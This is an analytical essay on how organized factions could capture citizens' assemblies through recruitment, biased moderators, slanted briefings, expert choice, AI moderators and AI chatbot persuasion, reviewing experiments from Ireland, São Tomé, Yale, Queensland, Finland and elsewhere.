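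The limit disappears if anyone may apply, as they could for an assembly in the Polish city of Łódź. Spada and Peixoto describe an open forum in which the Obama White House invited the public to submit questions online and vote on them. Some 92,000 people took part and cast about 3.6 million votes. Seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalizing marijuana, after a campaign by NORML, a group that supports legalization. Spada and Peixoto doubt that random selection makes a small body representative, but would keep it as a fair way to stop organized minorities from taking over.

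Larger pools can reduce the gains from lying, but they don't help against this kind of campaign, because twice as many invitations reach twice as many supporters. A quota on opinions would help, since it caps the seats for each side. But opinions can't be verified, so the quota gives people on the over-represented side a reason to lie about theirs. Flanigan and colleagues suggest that organizers could make manipulation harder by dropping quotas on characteristics with very uneven volunteering, which would often include opinions. Organizers may therefore have to choose between protecting against mobilized supporters and protecting against individual liars.

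The public may have its own view of which characteristics matter. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes two British surveys in which 1,151 and 576 people chose between hypothetical assembly members. The descriptions included common characteristics such as age and education, plus party affiliation, concern about climate change or both. The researchers argue that organizers need to know which characteristics citizens care about before they can design good quotas.

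Some assemblies also exclude campaigners. The Wexford Echo (2016) reported in October that the Irish Citizens' Assembly had replaced a member who had campaigned for a pro-choice group four years earlier and still belonged to it, though he was inactive. The assembly accepted people with opinions on abortion but not campaigners or lobbyists. The report does not say whether he had hidden his past or whether the group had anything to do with his joining.

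### The Irish recruitment failure of 2018

The same assembly later had a more serious problem with its recruiters. Interviewers from the polling company Red C recruited its 99 citizen members by calling at every *n*th house in randomly chosen areas, with quotas for age, gender and social class. There was no volunteer pool or selection algorithm. The assembly refused direct applications, and interviewers were not allowed to recruit friends or family members together. Recruitment continued long after the first meeting because members kept leaving. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page records 53 replacements.

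Thirteen of the new members joined for the meeting of 13 and 14 January 2018, on how Ireland should run referendums. The Citizens' Assembly's *statement from the citizens assembly* reported that one recruiter had found seven of them by telephone, through friends and family, instead of door to door. RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise* reported that three other recruiters had found the remaining six properly, and that the assembly had agreed to pay recruiters more because the search was late and complex. The secretariat discovered the breach through a random check, but only after the seven had voted. It removed them, and Red C suspended the recruiter, according to The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited*.

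The assembly's chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, concluded that because of the seven votes, nobody could determine the majority view on four questions. On one of them, the recorded majority was 52%, a lead of at most four votes in a body of 99. She let the other results from that weekend stand and promised to describe the problem in full in the assembly's report to parliament.

Red C's audit found an isolated breach by one recruiter, and nobody has shown that the recruiter meant to help a faction, so this was not capture. But a recruiter who wanted to help a faction could have used the same shortcut to pick acquaintances for their opinions. The recruiter filled seven seats with certainty, while the five liars in the worked example could expect to get only two.

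Campaigners also used the breach to attack the assembly as a referendum on abortion approached. The assembly had recommended changes to Ireland's abortion law in 2017, before any of the seven joined. A spokeswoman for Save the 8th, which opposed the changes, called the assembly an "unrepresentative sham", according to The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly chair has ‘full confidence’ in recruitment process*, and the Pro Life Campaign demanded an independent audit of all the assembly's recruitment.

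## Experiments on biased moderators

A faction that fails to get its supporters chosen as members could still try to win over the moderators. There are fewer moderators than members, and members expect them to be fair. The faction's gain would depend on how far one person leading a discussion can move the group. The best measurements come from two field experiments, which used random assignment in real settings, although neither took place in a body drawn by lot.

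### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

The African island state of São Tomé and Príncipe held a national consultation on its economic priorities, with meetings in every part of the country. According to *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland 2013), the organizers picked discussion leaders at random from a group of civil society leaders and public officials, and some led more than one meeting. Leaders were also assigned to meetings at random, so they faced similar audiences on average. If meetings under one leader kept reaching different conclusions from meetings under another, the leaders were probably the reason.

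Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, estimated that the identity of a meeting's leader accounted for more than a third of the variation between meetings in many cases. Some leaders did not go where the organizers had sent them, so the researchers also built a measure based on the leader assigned to each meeting.

Humphreys and colleagues use a simple model to explain what this share means. Suppose a group choosing between two options would pick the first with probability *q* if left alone. A share α of leaders prefer the first option, and a leader who dislikes the group's choice manages to overturn it with probability β. The share of variation due to leaders is then

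R² = α(1 − α)β² / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* = (1 − β)*q* + αβ

and *p* is the overall probability that a meeting picks the first option. R² can never exceed β. If leaders and groups are both evenly divided, R² equals β², so a share of one third would mean that leaders overturn about 58% of the choices they dislike. The paper therefore treats the share as a lower bound on leaders' influence.

However, the bound applies to the true share, and the share measured in a sample tends to be too high. When each leader runs only a few meetings, their averages will differ by luck even if leaders have no influence. With 40 leaders running four meetings each, luck would produce a share of about 25% on average. Humphreys and colleagues later posted a note on interpreting the share, along with confidence intervals for it. The same problem affects other studies of leaders. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry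 and Fowler used a test that allows for chance and found significant effects of political leaders but little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance.

Chance alone cannot explain the São Tomé result. After allowing for differences between locations, Humphreys and colleagues could reject the hypothesis of no leader effect at the 5% level in seven of twelve cases, whereas chance would produce fewer than one such rejection on average. Leaders clearly mattered, but "over a third" is a rough estimate of how much.

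Surveys of individuals suggest that leaders affected what the meetings concluded more than what people privately thought. Average opinions did not change significantly on any question except taxes, where the average preferred rate fell from 16% to 11%. But averages would hide the leaders' influence if different leaders pushed in opposite directions, and people may have repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent. The leaders also reported their groups' conclusions, and the experiment could not separate the effects of this role from those of moderating. A leader could have changed the result by persuading people, by making some of them reluctant to speak, or by reporting something the group had not concluded. Secret ballots would protect a citizens' assembly's final votes from such misreporting, but moderators often sum up what their tables said at earlier stages.

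Groups tended to agree with these leaders, but the researchers recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, so the discussion might have influenced the leaders too. Spada and Vreeland consider this unlikely, because it would require leaders who were both very influential and very easily influenced. Nobody told the leaders to favour anything, so the experiment doesn't show how far a leader could sway a group on purpose.

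### Open advocacy at Yale

Spada and Vreeland tested deliberate influence in the autumn of 2007, in an introductory politics course that Vreeland taught at Yale. The 107 students voted on their own course requirements, and the majority's choice bound the whole class. They did not know they were in an experiment. In 24 groups of four to six, they discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam.

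A graduate student moderated each group. For each discussion, a random draw decided whether the moderator would stay neutral or back one of the two options. Moderators who backed an option read out three short arguments for it, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. One script warned students not to be fooled into thinking that short papers take less time, because coming up with ideas is the hardest part. These moderators also nodded or shook their heads as students spoke.

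| Decision | Vote with neutral moderators | Moderator backed the less popular option | Moderator backed the more popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requirement | 83% for three short papers, 17% for one short and one long | Support for the long paper rose by 20.5 points | Support for three short papers rose by 14 points |
| Exam requirement | 93.9% for a midterm and a final, 6.1% for one cumulative final | Support for the midterm option fell by 19.8 points | Support for the cumulative final fell by 6.1 points, to zero |

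Moderators who backed the popular option had little room to add votes, and their effects were statistically weak. The 14-point shift was significant only at the 10% level and disappeared once Spada and Vreeland controlled for students' earlier preferences. The effects of backing the less popular option were more robust. The 20.5-point shift was significant at the 5% level or better in every analysis, and the 19.8-point shift in all but one. Spada and Vreeland trust the writing vote more, because the first discussion may have influenced the second.

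These results rest on very few people. The 20.5-point shift corresponds to 12 of 32 students choosing the long paper, against 7 of 41 in the neutral groups. Spada and Vreeland also treated the 107 students as independent, although everyone in a group heard the same script and then talked to one another. If votes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the true margin of error would be about 30% wider, and the 20.5-point shift would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level. The experiment is good evidence that moderators can move votes, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

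Another result may matter more for covert influence, because it suggests that a moderator might help one side with a procedure that looks entirely fair. In about half of the design, a second random draw imposed a rule that everyone must have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. The rule raised support for the less popular writing option by about 17 points regardless of what the moderator did, nearly as much as open advocacy did. It had no significant effect in the exam vote, perhaps because so few students were in the minority.

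Spada and Vreeland suspect that their experiment understates the effect of biased moderators elsewhere. The moderators complained that the script paralysed them, and the students understood and cared about the issue, which usually makes people harder to persuade. In 2009 one of the researchers sat in on weekly meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where moderators interrupted, shouted and warned that people who criticized the city government would get no city money for their projects.

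The effect could also be smaller in a citizens' assembly. Its members have days to hear evidence and opposing speakers, while the students had 15 minutes and heard the moderator's last argument just before voting. The undergraduates may also have seen their graduate student moderator as an expert on writing papers, and the scripts appealed to the moderator's own experience. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory study by Park in which moderators had more influence when participants regarded them as more expert.

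Even if the full effect carried over, a single biased moderator would change few votes. Suppose the 151-member assembly from the earlier example, in which a lobby needs 16 more votes, sits at 19 tables of about eight. A shift of 20.5 points at one table would add fewer than two votes, so the lobby would need about ten moderators. If each had a 0.1 probability of reporting the approach, the lobby would stay undetected with probability 0.35. The probability would be 0.19 if it approached 16 members directly, and 0.9 if it approached only the head organizer, who could choose and brief all the moderators.

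A faction could also place a persuader among the participants. Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025), in *Leaders in Social Movements*, ran an experiment with unions in Myanmar before a national minimum wage negotiation. They put union leaders into randomly chosen discussion groups of workers, and the leaders built consensus around the union's preferred policy. But the workers may already have trusted the union, and the leaders had unusual ability and personality traits that helped them influence others. A lottery would rarely seat many such people.

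### What neutral moderation changes

Organizers train professional moderators to stay neutral, so two studies of neutral moderation are closer to normal practice. The smaller took place in Magdeburg, Germany, in June 2019. Researchers gave three groups of citizens, 17 people in all, up to three hours to suggest how to make the city centre more attractive to pedestrians. One group of five had no moderator. A group of seven had a moderator who led them through a planned series of exercises, alone, in pairs and together. The third group, also of five, used dynamic facilitation, in which participants speak to the moderator one at a time while the moderator writes their points on charts.

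The groups differed mostly in how participants experienced the process. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.9 in the group with planned exercises, 4.8 under dynamic facilitation and 3.8 without a moderator. People in the dynamic facilitation group were the most likely to say they had heard very different perspectives, but they found it hardest to contribute their ideas. Speaking time was distributed similarly in all three groups, and the two people who spoke least in each were women.

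Each style was used in only one group, so these differences could easily come from the people involved. The researchers also did not measure whether any style favoured particular recommendations. In the group without a moderator, a man proposed a way of working, others looked unconvinced but did not object, and he went on to take 31.4% of the speaking time. Removing the moderator may therefore let a participant take over the role and steer the group without any duty to be neutral.

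The Finnish study was much larger and had random assignment. Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* describes a deliberative poll of 671 people on drug policy and on fuel prices and taxes. The organizers recruited them from a random sample of 30,000 Finns. Some participants met with human moderators, either in person or on Zoom, and the rest used an online platform with automated moderation. All received the same briefing materials, talked in groups of about ten and could question experts.

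Opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarized in all three conditions. The size of the changes differed slightly, but Herne and Grönlund conclude that the type of moderation did not affect the outcome. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had predicted this result in an earlier abstract for the same study.

The Finnish groups with automated moderation also became less polarized, which counts against Spada and Vreeland's suggestion that deliberative polls might avoid polarization because professional moderators prefer consensus and unintentionally encourage it. A human moderator's preference for consensus is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The study is much less reassuring about capture, because all three conditions were meant to be neutral. The results might have been very different if a faction had changed the software's instructions or briefed the human moderators.

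### AI moderators and AI-written summaries

Software can now do more than manage speaking turns. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) is the best study of whether it steers groups. It is by Parisi, Thain and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models they tested. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities in five-minute text chats. The groups' choices determined how $7,200 in real donations was split between nine charities, and groups that agreed more had more weight.

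The larger experiment had 675 participants in 225 groups. Each group went through three rounds in random order, one without a moderator and two with an AI moderator. In one moderated round the AI mostly summarized, and in the other it stepped in when it detected problems such as people agreeing too quickly. Neither version significantly increased agreement, but both changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting moderator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one.

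Nobody had instructed the AI to disfavour that charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the moderators repeated the splits participants had proposed, which made unusual proposals more prominent and seem more legitimate. A human moderator who sums up could do the same, but the experiment had no human moderators for comparison. The analysis of charities was also exploratory, not a planned main test. The two shifts are still unlikely to be flukes, because each had a p-value below 0.001, low enough to survive a strict correction for testing nine charities under two kinds of moderator.

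Participants preferred having an AI moderator to having none, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI shifted the money. Evaluators of citizens' assemblies usually ask members whether the moderator was fair, but the answers might not reveal this kind of influence.

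AI moderation does not always change decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member held only part of the relevant information. Groups with an AI moderator shared more of it, but neither the AI nor a human moderator significantly changed the final choice. This result is compatible with the charity study, because Alsobay's task had a best answer that groups could reach only by pooling facts, whereas dividing money among charities depends on values. Most questions that citizens' assemblies consider involve values, so the charity result may be the better guide.

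AI can also write the summaries and draft statements that a group votes on. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine turns members' written opinions into a group statement, then revises it after they criticize the draft. The company tested it on 5,734 UK residents in 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the system's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements tended to give minorities too much weight.

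General-purpose models make the opposite mistake. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that their summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. An organizer who knew this could favour the majority or the minority by choosing which tool to use, and could defend either choice on other grounds.

Editing creates a similar risk. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to improve people's posts on political and social topics. The models shifted the posts' positions in predictable directions, even when told to preserve the meaning. The direction correlated moderately (*r* = 0.41) with the opinions the models expressed when asked directly, but on atheism, for example, the models expressed a favourable opinion and still tended to make posts less favourable to it. A model's stated opinions would therefore be a poor predictor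 of how it would edit an assembly's recommendations.

All these biases were unintended. A small experiment suggests that deliberately instructing a chatbot to be biased can have a larger effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. But the chatbot was openly opinionated, and nobody else was there to answer it.

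### The missing experiment

No study has yet tested covert bias by a trained moderator in a real citizens' assembly. Such a moderator would favour one side through the job's ordinary choices, such as whom to call on and what to sum up, without arguing for it. The Yale result on speaking rules and the charity result on repeated proposals suggest that choices like these can sway a group, but nobody has measured the effect of making them deliberately over several weekends.

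It is also unknown whether members or colleagues would notice a moderator's bias. Organizers in the German-speaking part of Belgium once replaced a moderator, but organizers can do this only if somebody spots a problem first. Moving members between tables, as Climate Assembly UK did every day, might dilute one moderator's bias or expose more members to it.

This experiment would be hard to run on a body that advises a government, because researchers would have to deceive its members and might distort its advice. Spada and Vreeland reduced the risk of distortion by having moderators push in both directions, so that the final result of each vote stayed the same. Researchers could copy this design in a deliberative poll using covert methods, then tell participants and ask which moderators they had suspected.

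## Experiments on one-sided information and persuasion

A faction with no influence over the moderators could still shape the beliefs members bring to the discussion. It could campaign among the public before the draw and during the assembly, or get the organizer to circulate a slanted briefing. Discussion might correct these beliefs, because some members may know better, but it might not if everybody got them from the same source.

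### Framing and conversation

A frame presents an issue so that one consideration looks most important, and it can do this without changing the facts. A newspaper can describe a limit on political donations as a restriction on free speech or as a curb on special interests, and readers of the two versions tend to form different opinions about the same law.

Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested whether conversation weakens the influence of one-sided framing. Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or special interests. Some then gave their opinions without discussing the issue. Others first discussed it in small groups, either with people who had all read the same version or with a mixture of the two. The frames moved opinions as much in the same-version groups as among people who had no discussion, but the effect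 disappeared in the mixed groups. Among the other participants, it had gone when the researchers questioned them again about ten days later.

An outside campaign usually reaches members unevenly, so a randomly drawn table will often include people who have heard different things. A briefing gives every member the same version, so the whole assembly is like the groups that shared one frame. On this evidence, discussion should correct a slanted briefing less easily than an equally slanted advertising campaign. However, the experiment used one short article and one conversation, whereas assembly members can question speakers and look things up between weekends. The effect of a slant in the first weekend's papers might also have worn off by the final vote, unless later sessions kept repeating it.

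Mixing members protects them less when the campaign is more lopsided. Suppose one side reaches ten times as many members as the other, and each member has absorbed the message of exactly one side. A randomly filled table of eight has a (10/11)^8, or about 0.47, probability of including nobody from the weaker side, so nearly half the tables would hold a one-sided conversation. If organizers reshuffle the tables every day, the probability that a given member never sits with anyone from the weaker side falls to about 0.02 after six days. These probabilities measure protection only if one dissenting voice is enough to undo the framing effect, and a lone dissenter may well keep quiet.

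### The Bloomfield Track jury

Real campaigns can go on for years. In January 2000, researchers at the Australian National University convened a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a 30-kilometre road through the Daintree rainforest that had divided northern Queensland since the 1980s. When the road was built, protesters buried themselves up to their necks in the bulldozer's path. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes the dispute as symbolic politics, in which organized groups win support with powerful images that few people examine. Opponents said that sediment from the road would damage the coral reefs just offshore. Supporters said that the isolated communities at its northern end had a right of access.

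Twelve people, chosen by stratified random selection, spent a day inspecting the road, two days questioning witnesses and a fourth day writing their report. Before and after, each of them privately ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. The number of jurors who ranked closure first rose from two to seven, the number who ranked it last fell from seven to zero, and its average rank improved from 3.9 to 1.75. Three jurors moved it from last to first. The five who did not rank closure first at the end wanted to keep the road open without upgrading it, and agreed that proof of damage to the forest or reefs would change their minds.

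Both symbols lost their force as the jury proceeded. Research presented to the jury had found no harm to the reefs. The claim about access weakened when jurors learned that the government was already upgrading an inland route, and when a witness explained that residents often used the track to reach cheaper shops in the south. Jurors asked whether the trip was still cheaper after counting fuel, wear on the vehicle and road maintenance.

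Niemeyer and Blamey conclude that deliberation freed jurors from manipulation. Their evidence is weak because it comes from twelve people, with no comparison group. Jurors may instead have exchanged the campaigners' claims for the witnesses' claims. The environmental side got a majority for the outcome it had always wanted, even though its best-known argument had collapsed. One of the two most influential witnesses appears to have been the mayor of Douglas Shire, who had campaigned against the road in the 1980s. Jurors knew this, and many expected to distrust him. He accepted the evidence on the reefs, talked instead about how a series of small upgrades could open the region to development, and won them over. Because he did this openly, it was persuasion and not capture. A lobby could still learn from him that giving up the weakest claim makes a witness more credible on the others.

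Accidents also shaped what the jurors saw. Their bus ran late and turned back ten kilometres short of the Bloomfield River, so they got out on the steepest stretch of road, surrounded by rainforest, and never met the communities further on. Niemeyer and Blamey think the stop made jurors more conscious of the forest, and that visiting the communities might have made them more conscious of the case for access. Two community groups then refused to testify because they distrusted the process, which left local councillors to speak for residents. Nobody planned these events, but an organizer who wanted the road closed could have arranged them all, and it would have been very hard to tell that they were deliberate.

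Because such accidents can change a vote, Niemeyer and Blamey want policymakers to give more weight to a jury's reasons than to its preferred option. Published reasons would help outsiders notice a missing argument. They would help less against skilfully slanted evidence, because jurors can only reason from the evidence they have. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues later argued in *How Deliberation Happens* (2023) that ordinary people can readily reason well about politics when conditions are right. In a citizen body, the organizer sets most of those conditions.

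### Separating information from discussion

A faction should target the briefing and the list of speakers if members change their minds mostly while reading and listening, and the moderators if they do so mostly while talking. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer use the Bloomfield Track jury to argue that reading and listening matter more, because jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. But the two phases were not cleanly separate. By the time of the survey at the end of the third day, the jurors had already held four sessions among themselves and had conferred in private before questioning witnesses.

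Random assignment gives a cleaner comparison. In March 2002, 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns attended a weekend deliberative poll on the future of the regional airport and on whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses. For *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport first and eight to discuss tax sharing first. Participants answered the same questions by telephone beforehand, on paper after the first session, and again at the end. By the midpoint, everyone had received the briefing on both issues and had had time to talk about them at home, but each half had formally deliberated on only one.

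Farrar and colleagues measured opinions on scales from −1 to 1. The table shows how far participants moved from local control of tax revenue toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, and how far they moved away from expanding the airport.

| Issue and period | Groups that discussed it in the first session of the period | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, telephone survey to midpoint | 0.313 | −0.012 |
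| Revenue sharing, midpoint to end | 0.318 | 0.090 |
| Airport, telephone survey to midpoint | 0.168 | 0.085 |

On revenue sharing, the briefing and conversations at home changed almost nobody's views, while the sessions changed them a lot. (One sentence in the paper swaps the first two figures between the halves, but the rest of the analysis fits only this reading.) On the airport, both halves shifted somewhat before the midpoint and the gap between them was not statistically significant, so much of that smaller change probably happened before anyone arrived.

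Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about the airport. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. If they are right, a lobby that campaigns for years before the draw could leave members with opinions that a weekend of deliberation barely changes, much as Landa and Pevnick feared. In the Bloomfield Track jury, however, four days were enough to overturn opinions formed during a long and bitter public dispute. Two issues in one city and twelve jurors in Queensland are too little evidence to show which pattern is more common.

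A much larger experiment in Tanzania included a group that received only information. After the country found large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,000 adults about what to do with the revenue. According to IGC's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?*, 400 of those adults came together for two days of films, small-group discussion and questions to experts. Another group was invited only to a screening of the documentary. Both groups learned roughly the same amount, but only the people who deliberated changed their opinions. They became more supportive of independent oversight of the gas money, limits on government borrowing and selling the gas abroad, and turned sharply against distributing the revenue as cash.

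The last change brought participants closer to the views of the Tanzanian policy elites whom Sandefur and colleagues had polled separately, which could suggest that the experts steered them. The other results make that less likely. Participants still wanted to spend the money quickly, which is what economists most often warn against, and groups did not move toward the views of their randomly assigned facilitators.

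Both experiments combined discussion among participants with questions to experts, so we can't tell which of the two produced the results. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues separated them in a 2017 experiment, reported in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. They recruited 402 constituents of two US senators, Mike Crapo and Thom Tillis, to consider immigration reform. The senators did not take part but had agreed to receive a report on the results. One group of 198 discussed the issue in moderated online text chats. A second group of 102 worked alone through the same videos and trade-offs, on screens that made it hard to rush. The remaining 102 had access to the same material but could skip it.

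Minozzi and colleagues combined 41 survey questions into nine outcomes, such as knowledge, trust and satisfaction. Discussion raised the outcomes by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and solitary guided reflection by 3.3, relative to the group that could skip the material. The largest gains from discussion were in how people felt about the exercise. Satisfaction rose by 10 points after discussion and by 4 after solitary reflection, and people who had talked were also more likely to say they had changed their minds. But they did not learn more, as scores on a factual quiz rose by 4 points after discussion and by 7 after solitary reflection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

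The researchers did not measure which policies people ended up supporting, so the experiment cannot show whether talking changes opinions more than reading does. Like the charity experiment with AI moderators, it suggests caution about how members rate their own assembly, since talking made people happier with the process without making them better informed.

In New Haven and Tanzania, material that people read or watched on their own did little, at least on the less familiar questions, so these experiments don't support the conclusion that control of the briefing matters more than control of the discussion. But the organizers had designed all of this material to be balanced. Balanced arguments can cancel out and leave average opinion where it was, whereas a slanted briefing would push everyone the same way. None of the three experiments used a slanted briefing. They do show that a faction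 would gain more from controlling the sessions, which include the experts, than from controlling the booklet alone.

### Choosing and presenting experts

Organizers have little research to guide them when they choose experts. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) studied three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms. They list unsettled questions, including what role witnesses should play, how organizers should find and select them, and in what format witnesses should present evidence. They warn that citizen bodies can be highly open to manipulation if organizers handle witnesses badly.

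Each of these choices lets an organizer tilt the evidence without falsifying it. An organizer can introduce an advocate as a neutral specialist, so that members drop the suspicion they would otherwise apply. The Bloomfield Track jurors could adjust for the mayor's past because they knew about it, and their facilitator had told them at the start to treat all information sceptically. An organizer can also give one side an articulate speaker and the other a dull one, or let one side answer questions in person while the other sends a paper. Or the organizer may do nothing when a group refuses to appear, as happened in Queensland, and let members draw their own conclusions from its absence.

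Roberts and colleagues' study was not an experiment, and it did not measure how much different witnesses would have changed the result. Measuring that would take at least two bodies with the same question and different experts. Without such a comparison, it is very difficult to confirm or dismiss a complaint like Net Zero Watch's about the speakers at Climate Assembly UK.

### Persuasion by AI chatbots

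A lobby might also reach members one at a time, with a chatbot that argues its case and answers their objections. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive such conversations are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods mattered more than model size or tailoring arguments to the individual.

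The most effective models persuaded by filling their replies with factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of these claims and found that methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. This wouldn't deter a lobby that doesn't care about accuracy, and the lobby could probably train a suitable model itself.

During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*) randomly assigned nearly 6,000 people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model backing Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the model backing Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters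 shifted by about 10 points. Here too the models relied mainly on facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Both studies tested individuals talking alone with a chatbot, not members of a deliberating body. A 10-point shift on an opinion scale does not mean 10 more votes in every 100, because it changes the votes only of people already near the middle. Assembly members would also hear other arguments from experts and each other, which was enough to cancel the effect of a frame in Druckman and Nelson's experiment. But a lobby might persuade members more than these studies suggest, because the models tested are more than a year old and a lobby could talk to a member every evening for months.

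Much would depend on whether members used the same chatbot. If each consulted a different one, their tables would resemble Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups. If the organizer supplied one assistant for everybody, its slant would work like a slant in the briefing, except that every member would read different words and nobody could compare copies. An assembly's experts could catch a chatbot's false claims, but only if a member repeats them at the table, and a claim that persuaded somebody at home may never come up there.

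## Experiments on group polarization

If a lobby shifts members' opinions before they meet, through advertising, a slanted briefing or a chatbot, the discussion could then reduce or increase that shift. Psychologists who study small groups have often found that groups polarize when they talk, but researchers who run deliberative polls have mostly found no such pattern.

### Why discussion might push a group further

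The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought psychologists' findings on group polarization into the debate about deliberation with *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) and *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000). The research began in 1961, when James Stoner asked male graduate students of industrial management how much risk they would accept in various situations, first alone and then as a group. Twelve of his thirteen groups tended to choose more risk than their typical member had, and members' private opinions also shifted toward risk. On other questions, such as whether to marry, researchers found that groups became more cautious. The direction of the shift depended on where a group started, and groups that began far from the middle of the scale moved most.

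Sunstein describes two main explanations, and researchers have found support for both. One is an unequal supply of arguments. If six of the eight people at a table want to close a road, they will probably hear more arguments for closing it than for keeping it open. Each supporter of closure also hears some new arguments for it and becomes more convinced.

The other explanation is social comparison. People want to be seen, and to see themselves, as holding an admired position, such as being bolder than average. They learn where the average lies only when others state their views, and those who fall short of it then shift. In one experiment, people who learned the others' positions without discussion shifted about half as much as people who talked. Sunstein notes that those who didn't talk may have been treating the others' views as evidence rather than trying to look good. The difference between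 the two explanations matters to organizers because a balanced briefing can supply missing arguments but can't remove the wish to look good.

Sunstein argues that polarization depends on where a group starts, not on whether its starting view was sensible, so a shift after discussion is no sign that the group's judgment has improved. He still wants people to deliberate, but in groups with varied members. He reports that groups split evenly between opposing camps tend to move toward the middle if their members are flexible. He also sees some value in like-minded groups, because mixed groups tend to give the least weight to low-status members.

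Sunstein conceded from the start that Fishkin's deliberative polls do not polarize systematically. He attributed this to the polls' setting, in which organizers present material on each issue. In the experiments he relied on, participants supplied all the arguments themselves.

### Polarization, homogenization and domination

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) separately defines three changes that critics of deliberation often confuse, one of which is polarization. Suppose a group rates a proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and its average rating before discussion is 60. If the average moves to 65, the group has polarized, because it has moved toward the nearer end of the scale. If it moves to 55, the group has moderated.

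Homogenization means that members' opinions move closer together, which Luskin and colleagues measure as a fall in standard deviation. If five members start at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 and finish at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, the group has homogenized without polarizing, because its average is still 60.

Domination means that the group's average moves toward the starting average of its socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education. A move from 60 to 65 counts as both polarization and domination if the men in the group started at an average of 70, but only as polarization if they started at 50, because the group then moves away from them. The term covers only the change in opinion, not who talks most.

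A group moderates in this sense when it moves away from the end of the scale it started nearer to, so it can still reach an extreme result, such as by falling from 60 to 10. A group that moved from 60 to 45 because of a slanted briefing would also count as having moderated, so a low rate of polarization doesn't show that nobody steered a group.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado and Finland

The clearest modern evidence for Sunstein's view is *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007). The study brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples among themselves, with little structure. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

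In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers report that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike. So people had changed their minds as well as their public statements, and a secret ballot after the discussion would not have undone the shift. But the sample was small, and because every group was like-minded, the experiment can't show what a mixed group would have done.

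In a Finnish experiment, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) surveyed people about immigration, invited those with either permissive or restrictive views, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups (*Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*). All the groups deliberated under rules meant to encourage a fair exchange of reasons. The experiment had 207 participants, according to *Talking with like-minded people* by Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund.

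The like-minded groups did not generally polarize, which suggests that good procedures can counteract a one-sided membership. Luskin and colleagues count the experiment among those with results like their own. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the procedures, because every group that discussed immigration used them. The Colorado and Finnish experiments also differ in topic, political culture and how researchers recruited participants, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the procedures.

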